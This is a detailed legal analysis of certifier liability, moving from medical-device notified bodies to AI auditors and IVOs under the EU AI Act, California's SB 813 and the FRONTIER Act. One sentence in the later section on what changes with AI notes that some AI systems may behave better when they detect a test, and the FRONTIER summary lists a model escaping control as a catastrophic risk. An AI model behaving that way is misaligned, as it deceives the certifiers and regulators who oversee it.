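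Patients can be harmed by the lack of a useful device as well as by a bad one. But the Commission's explanation gives no figures on what surprise visits have found or how much they add to overall costs. The Commission did no formal impact assessment because it considered the changes targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives. Of the 427 responses to its consultation, 199 came from companies, five from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation.

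The manufacturers' association MedTech Europe (2026) supports targeted surprise visits. It argues that notified bodies would have more time for devices that raise real concerns if they spent less time on repetitive checks of established products. The argument is sensible when the available data can reveal a problem, but a dishonest manufacturer may be able to keep signs of the problem out of those data.

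In July 2026 notified bodies sent an open letter to EU lawmakers opposing the changes. Joachim Bühler, managing director of TÜV-Verband, the German TÜV companies' trade association, said that inspectors would often discover defects only after someone became suspicious or patients had been hurt. The association also warns in its press release, *Medizinprodukte*, that the reform threatens the economic basis of notified bodies. These bodies sell the audits that the Commission wants to cut, so lawmakers have reason to ask them for evidence. Bühler's point about detection is still sound, though it contrasts with TÜV Rheinland's defense in the PIP litigation, which was that the old law did not require surprise visits.

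Under the proposal's draft wording, a notified body would make a surprise visit if incident reports or other data on devices in use raised concerns, or if an authority requested one. In the PIP case, if TÜV's figures on ruptures are right, they would not have triggered a visit during most of the fraud, though PIP's poor handling of complaints might have.

However, the draft keeps another check that could have caught PIP. For most devices in the highest risk class, the notified body would still have to test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities a manufacturer bought or made with the number of finished devices. That comparison would have exposed PIP's missing gel purchases. The draft exempts "well-established" technologies, so the check would not cover silicone breast implants if authorities put them in that category.

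As a compromise, Team-NB (2026), the European association of notified bodies, proposed amending the parallel rules for diagnostic tests so that inspection frequency depends on both the device's risk and the manufacturer's record. This would direct attention to manufacturers with known problems, but a manufacturer that hides fraud successfully can also have a good record. Giving every manufacturer a small random chance of a surprise visit would help with this, as it did with the auditors in Gujarat, and would require far fewer visits than a fixed schedule.

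Notified bodies also need information to judge when a surprise visit is justified. RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, a newsletter for specialists in medical regulation, reports that a trade group has asked for notified bodies to get access to Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, for this purpose. Until they can see the relevant data, limiting surprise visits to known concerns would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

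The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. The European Parliament's health committee had approved a version that kept most of the Commission's text but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states' governments must also agree before the proposal can take effect.

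### Applying the evidence to product certifiers

The Gujarat auditors resemble product certifiers more than rating agencies do. They examined something physical, compared it with a fixed limit and were paid by the firm they examined. The reform would be easiest to copy where a second laboratory can repeat the first one's test, for example on a sample from a shop. It would be harder to copy for a management-system audit, because a factory's records and habits may change before a second auditor arrives, and competent auditors can disagree about whether a procedure is adequate.

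EU supervision of notified bodies shares some features with the Gujarat reform but lacks the most important ones. When an official observes an audit, the auditor knows about it, whereas the engineers in Gujarat checked readings that the auditor had already submitted. The Commission's proposal would let it set notified bodies' fees, which could reduce competition on price. But the proposal's stated aim is to make fees predictable and prevent excessive ones, and manufacturers would still choose their notified body. Gujarat's fixed fee was high enough to pay for proper measurements, but a low one could encourage notified bodies to do less work.

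The findings on rating agencies are harder to apply to certifiers. A rating is a forecast on a scale with many grades, so an agency can easily protect itself by rating a company one grade lower. A certifier usually has to pass or fail a product. It can be overcautious too, but the maker will notice and can object. A certifier can also often reduce its uncertainty by testing the product again, while a rating agency can't be sure whether a company will default, however much research it does. Liability may therefore produce more useful work from certifiers than it did from rating agencies.

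However, certifiers can withdraw from risky work, as TÜV Süd did after Brumadinho and the credit rating agencies did when the law made them liable as experts. The agencies' withdrawal is probably the Dodd-Frank evidence that applies most directly to certifiers, because it did not depend on any special feature of bonds.

Few studies directly test how liability affects certifiers of physical products, and the PIP rulings will be hard to use for this because the Medical Device Regulation took effect between the German ruling of 2020 and the French rulings of 2023. If notified bodies have become stricter since 2020, researchers could not tell from a simple before-and-after comparison whether they feared lawsuits or their new supervisors. A more convincing study would compare certifiers under different liability rules but the same supervision, or test whether those with more assets at risk responded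 more strongly.

Auditors in Gujarat became more honest without any new threat of lawsuits, so liability is not the only way to improve auditing. But the reform needed a regulator willing to give up the old system, an independent source of money for the audits, and engineers to repeat the measurements. Many voluntary certification schemes have none of these, and for them a lawsuit may be the only time anyone outside the industry examines the certifier's work.

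## What does AI law say about the liability of AI certifiers?

Lawmakers have written detailed rules about who may assess an AI system, but most of those rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 813, leave a careless assessor's liability to ordinary tort law. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead make licensed assessors immune from almost all claims over an AI catastrophe, but an assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unsafe.

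### Europe's notified bodies for AI

The AI Act of 2024 sets its main safety requirements for "high-risk" systems, and developers may assess many of these systems themselves. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, marking exams or scoring borrowers checks its own system, declares that the system complies and attaches the CE mark.

Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people at a distance, sorts them by sensitive traits or infers their emotions, may need a notified body's assessment. The developer may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised European standards or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise, including when no such standards or specifications exist, a notified body must examine the developer's quality-management system and technical documentation. Fewer developers may therefore need a notified body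 once the standards are finished. The developer chooses the notified body, unless the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, in which case a public authority does the assessment.

AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, is subject to the rules for that product. It counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside examination, in which case the product's usual notified body also checks whether the AI requirements are met. Some firms that certify implants and scanners will therefore certify AI too.

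The general-purpose models behind chatbots do not need a certificate from a notified body. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate their own models and answer to the Commission's AI Office. The companies that American lawmakers most want audited can therefore offer these models in Europe without a certificate.

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards were late.

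The AI Act requires more testing than the directive in the PIP case did. A notified body that is not satisfied with a developer's own tests of a biometric system must run adequate tests itself. It can ask for the training data and, as a last resort, for access to the model. It must also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer complies and the developer doesn't correct the problem. The court in *Schmitt* derived the duty to act on evidence from a very similar provision, so that duty probably applies to AI certifiers too.

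National authorities can fine a notified body that breaks its obligations up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two. An assessor with a turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €60,000, and none of it would go to victims.

### Can victims sue a European notified body?

Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires notified bodies to have "appropriate liability insurance" for their assessments, unless the member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. A victim could argue that this insurance must be meant to protect people who use the product or are exposed to it, because they are the most likely to suffer from a bad certificate. But a notified body also faces claims from its clients, for example from a developer that has to withdraw a wrongly certified system, so the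 insurance would have a purpose even if only clients could sue.

In *Schmitt*, the EU's highest court rejected the victim's argument even though the medical-device directive, like the AI Act, required notified bodies to have insurance. The court would probably reject the same argument under the AI Act, which gives victims no express right to damages from a notified body. The Act also sets no minimum amount of cover, so a policy that satisfies a regulator could still be far too small to compensate victims of widespread harm.

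Victims therefore have to rely on national law. In Germany, the 2020 ruling on TÜV should help them, because the AI Act also aims to protect health and safety. The Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well, which raises a question that the implant cases did not. If a certified face-recognition system misidentifies someone and the police arrest her, she may have no physical injury, and a German court would have to decide whether the Act's rules for notified bodies are meant to protect her from that kind of harm.

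An injured person will usually have an easier claim against the developer than against the certifier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, which makes it strictly liable for defects. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

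A certificate may help the developer show that its system met the safety requirements, which courts take into account when deciding whether a product is defective, but it is not a defence. The directive does not let a third party's contribution to the harm reduce a manufacturer's liability. Even if the certifier was partly at fault, the developer would have to pay the victim and then try to recover some of the money from the certifier under national law.

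The directive doesn't cover certifiers because it applies only to businesses that make a product or help bring it to market. People can still bring fault-based claims under national law. Those claims matter most if the developer is bankrupt or the loss falls outside the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or lost business profits. Recruitment and credit software can easily cause discrimination, but it rarely needs assessment by a notified body, so there may be no certifier to sue.

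In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal was mainly about developers and users of AI, but the presumption of causation might have helped people suing certifiers too.

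### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 establishes a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

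SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. A month later its sponsor replaced the text with a plan for private bodies, which the state's Attorney General would designate for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) trace what a certificate would have done for a developer in court:

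| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit if someone sues the developer |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, if the model had a certificate at the time |
| May 2025 | A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | No defence or presumption |
| As enacted, September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence, but does not decide the case |

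Under the March wording, a certificate would apparently have protected the developer even if the certifier had been careless. The victim might have had nobody to sue except the certifier. Under the May version, the certificate created a presumption in the developer's favor, which the victim could rebut with evidence that the developer had been careless. She would normally have to prove this in a negligence claim anyway, so the presumption was less useful to developers than it sounds, though it might have helped them defeat weak claims early.

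Both houses of California's legislature have passed SB 813, although some commentary describes it as a failed bill, probably because a Senate committee held it back on 23 May 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the sponsor revived it in January 2026 and that the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. The Assembly passed an amended version by 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day without a vote against.

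The law does not require developers to have an audit. If someone later sues an audited developer for harm, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". American courts often treat compliance with a safety standard similarly. The law makes the fact that an audit took place relevant whatever the auditor found, so a victim could try to use a critical audit against a developer that had ignored it.

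The audited company may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Losing the designation is the only sanction SB 813 provides for a careless IVO.

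SB 813 does not mention an IVO's liability to victims. Its evidence rule applies to lawsuits over the "development, modification, or use" of AI, and an IVO that audits a model does none of these. SB 813 also creates no liability merely for violating one of its standards, so a victim suing an IVO would have to rely on ordinary negligence.

California's earlier cases on certifiers therefore still apply. The drainpipe ruling, *FNS*, would help a victim whose injury came from something the IVO had agreed to check. An IVO would rely on *Artiglio* and *Dekens*, which limit a defendant's duty to the specific task it took on.

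A late amendment strengthened the IVO's side of this argument. An audit covered by the law originally assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, but in the final wording it assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO that agreed only to such an audit could argue that it had checked the developer's procedures and never agreed to find out whether the model was dangerous. It could still take on a wider duty by also agreeing to test the model.

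Causation is also harder to prove because the audits are voluntary. Unlike the pipe maker in *FNS*, a Californian developer can sell its product without the assessor's approval. A victim would need other evidence that a bad report would have stopped the release, such as proof that a customer insisted on a good one. The state agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, which makes it harder to argue that the IVO was doing the state's work.

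### Compulsory audits in Illinois and voluntary ones in Washington

Illinois made audits compulsory in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires major developers of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier AI, to have an independent third-party audit every year, StateScoop reported. The audit requirement does not necessarily give auditors the power to keep a model off the market, because a company may not have to pass the audit before releasing it. American courts have counted that power against certifiers when deciding whether they are liable.

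OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An accord cannot change state tort law, so it gives these auditors no immunity from claims by injured people. A court would look first at an auditor's contract to see which hazards the auditor had agreed to examine.

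### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national system run by a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that this count includes later substantial modifications. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the system unless Congress changed the law.

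The bill provides for two audits. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party each year to check whether it had followed that framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the findings.

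A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, which is harder than checking whether the company had followed its own rules. The developer would still choose its IVO, but the under secretary would set rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding sources.

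Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping someone make certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control.

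This test gives an IVO much more discretion than a drainpipe inspector has, because no code specifies how many useful answers outweigh a small chance of mass death. A victim would often struggle to prove that an IVO had weighed the two carelessly, but would have a better case if it had skipped a test or misread a result.

An IVO would report at least every six months to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep a bad report from the government. The developer would then have fourteen days to describe how it was addressing any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier report, it would have to send another within a week. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could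 then suspend or restrict the model.

The under secretary could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This resembles the repeat measurements that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, but the bill does not require that any particular share of assessments be repeated, or that a different IVO repeat them.

### How an IVO would lose its licence

Section 3(c) would require the under secretary to write rules for revoking licences. Revocation would be compulsory if an IVO had a materially misleading plan for its assessments, departed from that plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence from the AI industry, or used methods that new technology had made obsolete.

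The most unusual ground is that models the IVO verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" adequate safeguards. The government would not have to show that anyone had been hurt or that the IVO had been careless. To keep its licence, the IVO would have to prove that it reported the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out that remedy.

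An IVO can lose its licence under this exception even if it was careful. Suppose an IVO runs every recognised test on a model and finds nothing, and researchers later discover a way to make the model help build a biological weapon. If the safeguards were inadequate, the IVO would lose its licence because it had not reported the weakness. The rule is similar to strict liability in this respect, but the IVO would lose its business instead of paying damages. The final regulations might soften the rule, since they must also set out when corrective action is required.

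The bill has fines only for developers, not for IVOs. Under section 5, a developer could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent or omit anything important in its reports, and doing so would be another ground for revocation.

### The IVO's immunity from lawsuits

Section 5(q) would protect a licensed IVO from all federal and state claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed becomes reality. The protection depends on whether the IVO had a licence when it did the assessment, so an IVO that later lost its licence over the same model would remain immune.

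The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other medical products in public-health emergencies. Under that definition, an IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. Recklessness is not enough, and even an IVO that skipped important tests to keep a client might argue that it had no wrongful purpose.

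The victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. She could not win if the IVO had complied with its obligations under section 5 and the government's regulations and guidance. People who lost only property or money could not sue, even over deliberate wrongdoing. A hospital, for example, could not recover from the IVO for computers ruined in a catastrophic cyberattack.

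A victim would also have trouble getting evidence. She could not demand documents from the IVO until it had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled on any such request. Public versions of the assessment reports could omit trade secrets and security information, and the government's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Without a criminal investigation like the one that helped the women who sued TÜV in France, an American victim might be unable to describe the misconduct in enough detail to avoid dismissal.

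This immunity is much broader than the other protections that certifiers and similar bodies have won. Even under *Ultramares*, lenders could sue for fraud, and the EU's rule for rating agencies allows claims for gross negligence, though both rules concern financial losses rather than deaths.

The immunity would not cover every harm. If a model contributed to three deaths, for example, the victims' families could argue that this was not a catastrophic risk and sue the IVO under ordinary state law. The IVO could respond that it had agreed to assess only catastrophic risks, an argument similar to the one UL made over asbestos. An IVO that kept closely to its statutory task would be immune for the hazards it had agreed to examine and would often owe no duty for the rest.

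The immunity would not cover the annual auditors of large developers, because it applies only to licensed IVOs. It is unclear whether an IVO's subcontractors would be immune. The bill says that a subcontractor stands in the IVO's place and has the same obligations, but does not expressly give it the same protection. Victims who could not sue an IVO might therefore try to sue a small testing laboratory that it hired.

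A developer could apparently still sue an IVO for being too strict. If an IVO wrongly reported that a model was unsafe and a customer cancelled a contract, the loss would come from the report and not from a catastrophe. Germany's Federal Court of Justice worried about this imbalance in the TÜV case. An IVO could try to exclude such claims in its contract with the developer.

A good assessment would not protect the developer from victims' claims. The bill gives the developer no defence or presumption for having one, and states could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, which should include most negligence and product liability law. But the developer probably could not make a careless IVO share the damages, since the immunity covers all claims for loss resulting from the catastrophe.

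The July bill would also override state laws that impose new obligations on AI developers in areas such as third-party auditing. It would probably override Illinois's audit requirement. SB 813 is more likely to survive because it does not require developers to do anything.

| Law or bill | Who needs an outside assessment | Who picks the assessor | What it does for the developer in court | Sanction for a careless assessor | Assessor's liability to victims |
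|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some biometric systems and AI in some regulated products | Usually the developer | No defence, but may be useful evidence | Fine or loss of designation | Left to national law |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; audits are voluntary | The developer | Relevant evidence, not conclusive | Loss of designation | Not mentioned, so ordinary negligence law applies |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: annual audit | Large developers | The developer | No defence | None specified | Not mentioned, so state law applies |
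| FRONTIER Act, July text: IVO assessment | Very large developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | No defence | Loss of licence | Immune for catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury |

### The revised bill and its rivals

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Her office released a summary on 19 November 2026 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, so audits like those in Illinois could continue alongside the federal system. That change alone does not remove the IVOs' immunity, which could block victims' claims under state law even if the states kept their own audit rules.

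Two rival proposals appeared in early December. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and it also relies on IVOs. If an IVO's work helped decide whether a model was approved, the IVO would have more power over the model's release than a voluntary auditor in California. A victim could therefore more easily show that the IVO's mistake caused her injury, but this would not help her if legislation gave the IVO immunity.

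The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Victims would then have less need to sue an assessor, as long as the developer could pay.

Someone harmed because a government evaluator was careless would normally sue the United States. Federal law allows many negligence claims against the government but excludes those based on misrepresentation or on decisions that involve policy discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue after their child caught polio from a vaccine, because they alleged that officials had broken mandatory rules when approving it. Someone harmed by an AI model would therefore have a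 better chance if the law required evaluators to run specific tests than if it let them decide whether the model was safe enough.

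## Would current law make AI certifiers rigorous or lenient?

Current law gives an AI certifier good reason to be careful if it has substantial assets and has agreed to test for a hazard that could physically injure someone. The law does little to discourage leniency when the likely harm is discrimination or financial loss, or when the certifier is too small to pay damages. Instead of testing more, many certifiers will probably protect themselves by limiting what they promise.

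### Three invented cases

Most AI laws leave a careless assessor's liability to ordinary tort law, so the best guides are past rulings on certifiers of implants, drainpipes, ships and aircraft. Those rulings give a fairly clear answer for some AI harms and almost none for others.

Suppose a hospital buys software that recommends drug doses. The certifier had agreed to test it on patients with poor kidney function but tested too few to find a fault. The software recommends an overdose for such a patient, a nurse gives it, and the patient is permanently injured.

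An American court would probably find that the certifier owed the patient a duty. The certifier had undertaken to check for this hazard, the injury is physical and the hospital relied on the certificate, so this situation is closer to the Sacramento drainpipe case than to the UL asbestos case. An English court would probably follow the aircraft case if the law required the certificate. If the hospital merely preferred certified software, the outcome is less certain.

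In Germany the certifier would normally be a notified body, because such software generally counts as a medical device. The patient could then rely on the 2020 ruling against TÜV. That ruling applied the rules implementing the old directive, so extending it to the current regulation is conjecture, but the judges' reasoning would still apply. A French court would begin by considering whether the certifier was at fault.

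The patient could prove carelessness by comparing the certifier's test plan with its records, without establishing how safe dosing software should be. She would also have to show that a proper test would have exposed the fault and that this would have kept the software out of the hospital. The second point is easier to show if the law bans uncertified software. The certifier might blame the nurse for trusting the software, but hospitals buy it so that staff can rely on it, so a court would probably find that trust foreseeable.

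**A hiring model discriminates.** An employer screens applicants with a model that a certifier has passed as fair to women. The certifier miscalculated, and the model rejects a qualified woman.

A job applicant harmed by a certified hiring model would probably lose a suit against the certifier in the United States, England and Germany. The American rule on negligent undertaking requires physical harm, and a claim for misrepresentation is difficult because the certificate was meant to guide the employer, not her. English law restricts claims for financial loss just as tightly. In Germany she would need to show that the certifier had broken a statute, but developers of hiring software may assess their own systems under the AI Act, so a certifier they hire voluntarily has few statutory duties to break. French law is more promising because it does not separate financial loss from injury, but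 she would still have to prove that the employer would have dropped the model and that she had a real chance of the job. Suing the employer for discrimination would usually be easier.

New York City requires a bias audit for automated hiring tools, so the audit has a basis in public law. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Langenbucher points out that this ratio captures only some kinds of discrimination. An auditor who calculates it correctly has done the job, even if the tool discriminates in a way the ratio doesn't reveal.

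**A general-purpose model helps a stranger attack a hospital.** A certifier agreed to test whether the model would help with cyberattacks but ran only half the promised tests. A criminal uses the model to write malware that shuts down the hospital's computers. The hospital loses millions, and a patient dies because surgeons cannot open her scans.

The patient's family has a better claim than the hospital. An American court might find a duty to both, but the hospital could use the negligent undertaking rule only if the attack damaged its property, not if it just lost income. In England, the ruling that denied compensation to the *Nicholas H*'s cargo owners would weigh against the hospital. The family would have a stronger claim there, though English judges are reluctant to make one person pay for a stranger's crime. No European law requires a notified body's certificate for a general-purpose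 model, so German claimants would again lack a statute that imposes duties on the certifier.

The certifier could not easily call the crime unforeseeable, because it had agreed to test for this kind of misuse. Causation is a much better defence, because the attacker might have succeeded with a different model, and the developer might have released this one without a certificate. If Congress passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO might not need that defence, because it would be immune from most claims over attacks large enough to count as catastrophes.

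| Case | Duty in the US | Duty in England | Duty in Germany | Claim in France | Breach | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing system, injured patient | Likely | Likely if the law requires the certificate | Likely for a notified body | Likely | Provable from test records | Provable |
| Hiring model, rejected applicant | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Provable | Difficult |
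| Cyberattack, hospital's losses | Possible for damaged property | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Provable | Very difficult |
| Cyberattack, patient's death | Possible | Possible | Uncertain | Possible | Provable | Very difficult |

The predictions about the dosing system rest on close precedents. The predictions about the cyberattack, and about how French law would treat the hiring case, are mostly conjecture. Breach looks easy to prove in all three cases only because each certifier broke a promise about its own work or made a calculation error.

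### What changes when the product is AI

An AI certifier often has to work out with the client what to measure, whereas a pipe inspector can measure a pipe against a code. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she helps define a good result in every project. Langenbucher notes that financial auditors agree on what a "going concern" is, while researchers still disagree about what makes a model fair or explainable.

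The lack of standards will often help a careless certifier. The victim needs an expert to explain what a competent certifier would have done, and the certifier can usually find another expert who disagrees. Expert disagreement helped the blood-bank association win in California.

A careful certifier has no accepted standard to cite in its defense, and a jury may judge it with hindsight. Langenbucher warns that this uncertainty could lead risk-averse certifiers to recommend more monitoring than is useful. A draft European standard, prEN 18286, may eventually give courts a benchmark, though it covers how a company manages quality, not how its model behaves.

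Testing is also harder because the same input can produce different outputs. An AI agent, which takes a series of actions on its own, can encounter far more situations than anyone could test. Shea Brown, founder of the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that an outside auditor may have to test components separately and then judge that the whole is "probably safe to use". A court would struggle to call this approach careless unless someone could describe a better one.

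**Updates** make it unclear how long a certifier remains responsible. A certified model may behave differently after its developer changes it, and the certifier could argue that it vouched only for the version it examined. After the Rana Plaza collapse, Bureau Veritas made a similar argument about time. The argument fails if the certifier knows about a major update and leaves its mark in place, much as the plumbing association renewed a listing despite finding reprocessed plastic.

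**Limited access** can excuse a certifier that missed a fault because the developer would not let it look. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil-society groups, describes limited access as a common problem. A certifier does not have this excuse if it certified the part it had not seen, as Touche was accused of doing in *Ultramares*.

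The developer also holds most of the evidence a victim needs, including usage logs and earlier test results. In the cyberattack case, the logs might show whether the model helped the attacker.

Some AI systems may also behave better when they detect signs of a test, much as PIP changed its production process before each announced inspection. This could mislead even an honest, careful certifier.

Finally, many AI certifiers are judgment-proof, meaning too small to pay the damages they could owe, because a single faulty model can harm people through thousands of products. Insurance might help, but Brown wants policies designed for AI assessors rather than general professional cover. Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase demand for assurance in the long run, but says insurers currently need many of the same things that certifiers lack, so insurance is not yet an easy way to start the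 market.

Fathom says that evaluators face "open-ended liability", which keeps firms out of the business. The older rulings suggest that this fear is exaggerated for financial losses, where certifiers usually win. The fear is more reasonable for physical injuries, and legal fees could ruin a small firm even if it won its case.

### Who sells AI assurance, and who buys it

Accounting and consulting firms sell AI audits alongside their other services, and Langenbucher reports that PwC is the furthest along. Specialist auditors include BABL AI, Britain's Holistic AI and ORCAA, which Cathy O'Neil founded. EU countries were still designating notified bodies for AI in May 2026, and Germany's TÜV companies were likely candidates.

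Certifiers' customers are mostly companies that develop or use AI. According to Partnership on AI, they buy assurance because of regulation, liability or market expectations. Langenbucher adds that an insurer may insist on it, and that good documentation can help a developer defend against a product liability claim. She thinks consumers apply less pressure, because a company may find it cheaper to sell them a poor product and pay for the occasional lawsuit than to hire a certifier.

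The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke to people who work in assurance for a July 2025 report. They said that companies had too little incentive to use assurance without regulation, particularly liability rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*. The institute found no agreement on standards or on who should write them, and people from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to lead.

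The institute also expected deregulation to remove legal compliance as a motive for buying assurance. That now looks too pessimistic for the largest developers, since Illinois requires annual audits and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors. The prediction may still be right for the many smaller companies these measures do not cover.

Customers have trouble judging what they buy. Brown says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and Fathom reports that large companies turn to a handful of well-known names.

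### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance work, of helping companies obtain worthless security certificates. Many of its customers wanted a report under SOC 2, an American accountants' standard for protecting data, or a certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The whistleblower alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors, who then approved them without the necessary checks (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*).

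Delve denies this, saying that independent auditors issue the reports and that it gave customers only standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). Four days after its first response, Delve offered customers free repeat audits, TechInformed reported. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT.

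The accusations soon reached a court. Delve had reportedly handled certification for the company that makes LiteLLM, a software library used in AI products. On 27 March, hackers published two malicious versions of the library, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. The attack affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. An extortion group said it had taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor.

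Two women then brought a class action in Texas against Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker. ComplianceHub reports that their complaint alleges at least 494 fabricated compliance reports. These claims are unproven.

Even if the whistleblower is right, the claim against Delve faces serious obstacles. Delve says that it did not certify anyone. Mercor was not its customer, so the plaintiffs must connect Delve's work to Mercor through LiteLLM's certificates. They must also show that an honest audit would have prevented hackers from getting the credentials they used to publish the poisoned software. Stolen personal data is not a physical injury, so the rule that helped the owners of the Sacramento apartments may not help these plaintiffs. IANS Research warns that the companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal consequences themselves.

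Whatever the court decides, a compliance-software company can send an auditor a steady stream of clients, which may give it more influence over the auditor than any one client has. KPMG, which sells such audits itself, cites a warning in the *Journal of Accountancy* that these relationships threaten auditors' independence through undue influence and self-interest.

The disputed certificates covered data security, so the affair is not evidence that anyone has falsely certified an AI model's behaviour. But audits under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, also depend heavily on documents, which a dishonest firm could fabricate in much the same way.

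### Paying auditors whose quality is hidden

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) modelled a government that wants rigorous AI audits but cannot tell which auditors are rigorous. The auditor first chooses whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Unsafe companies work faster and are more likely to win the race to market, but a rigorous auditor may catch them and slow them down.

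In the main example, a rigorous auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a lenient one never does. Rigor leaves the auditor with a loss of 1 unit, while a lenient auditor breaks even. The interesting companies are those that behave safely only when their auditor is rigorous. With a government payment of 1.2 units, auditors facing such companies would earn:

| What the government does | Rigorous auditor | Lenient auditor |
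|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Pays every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pays only for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
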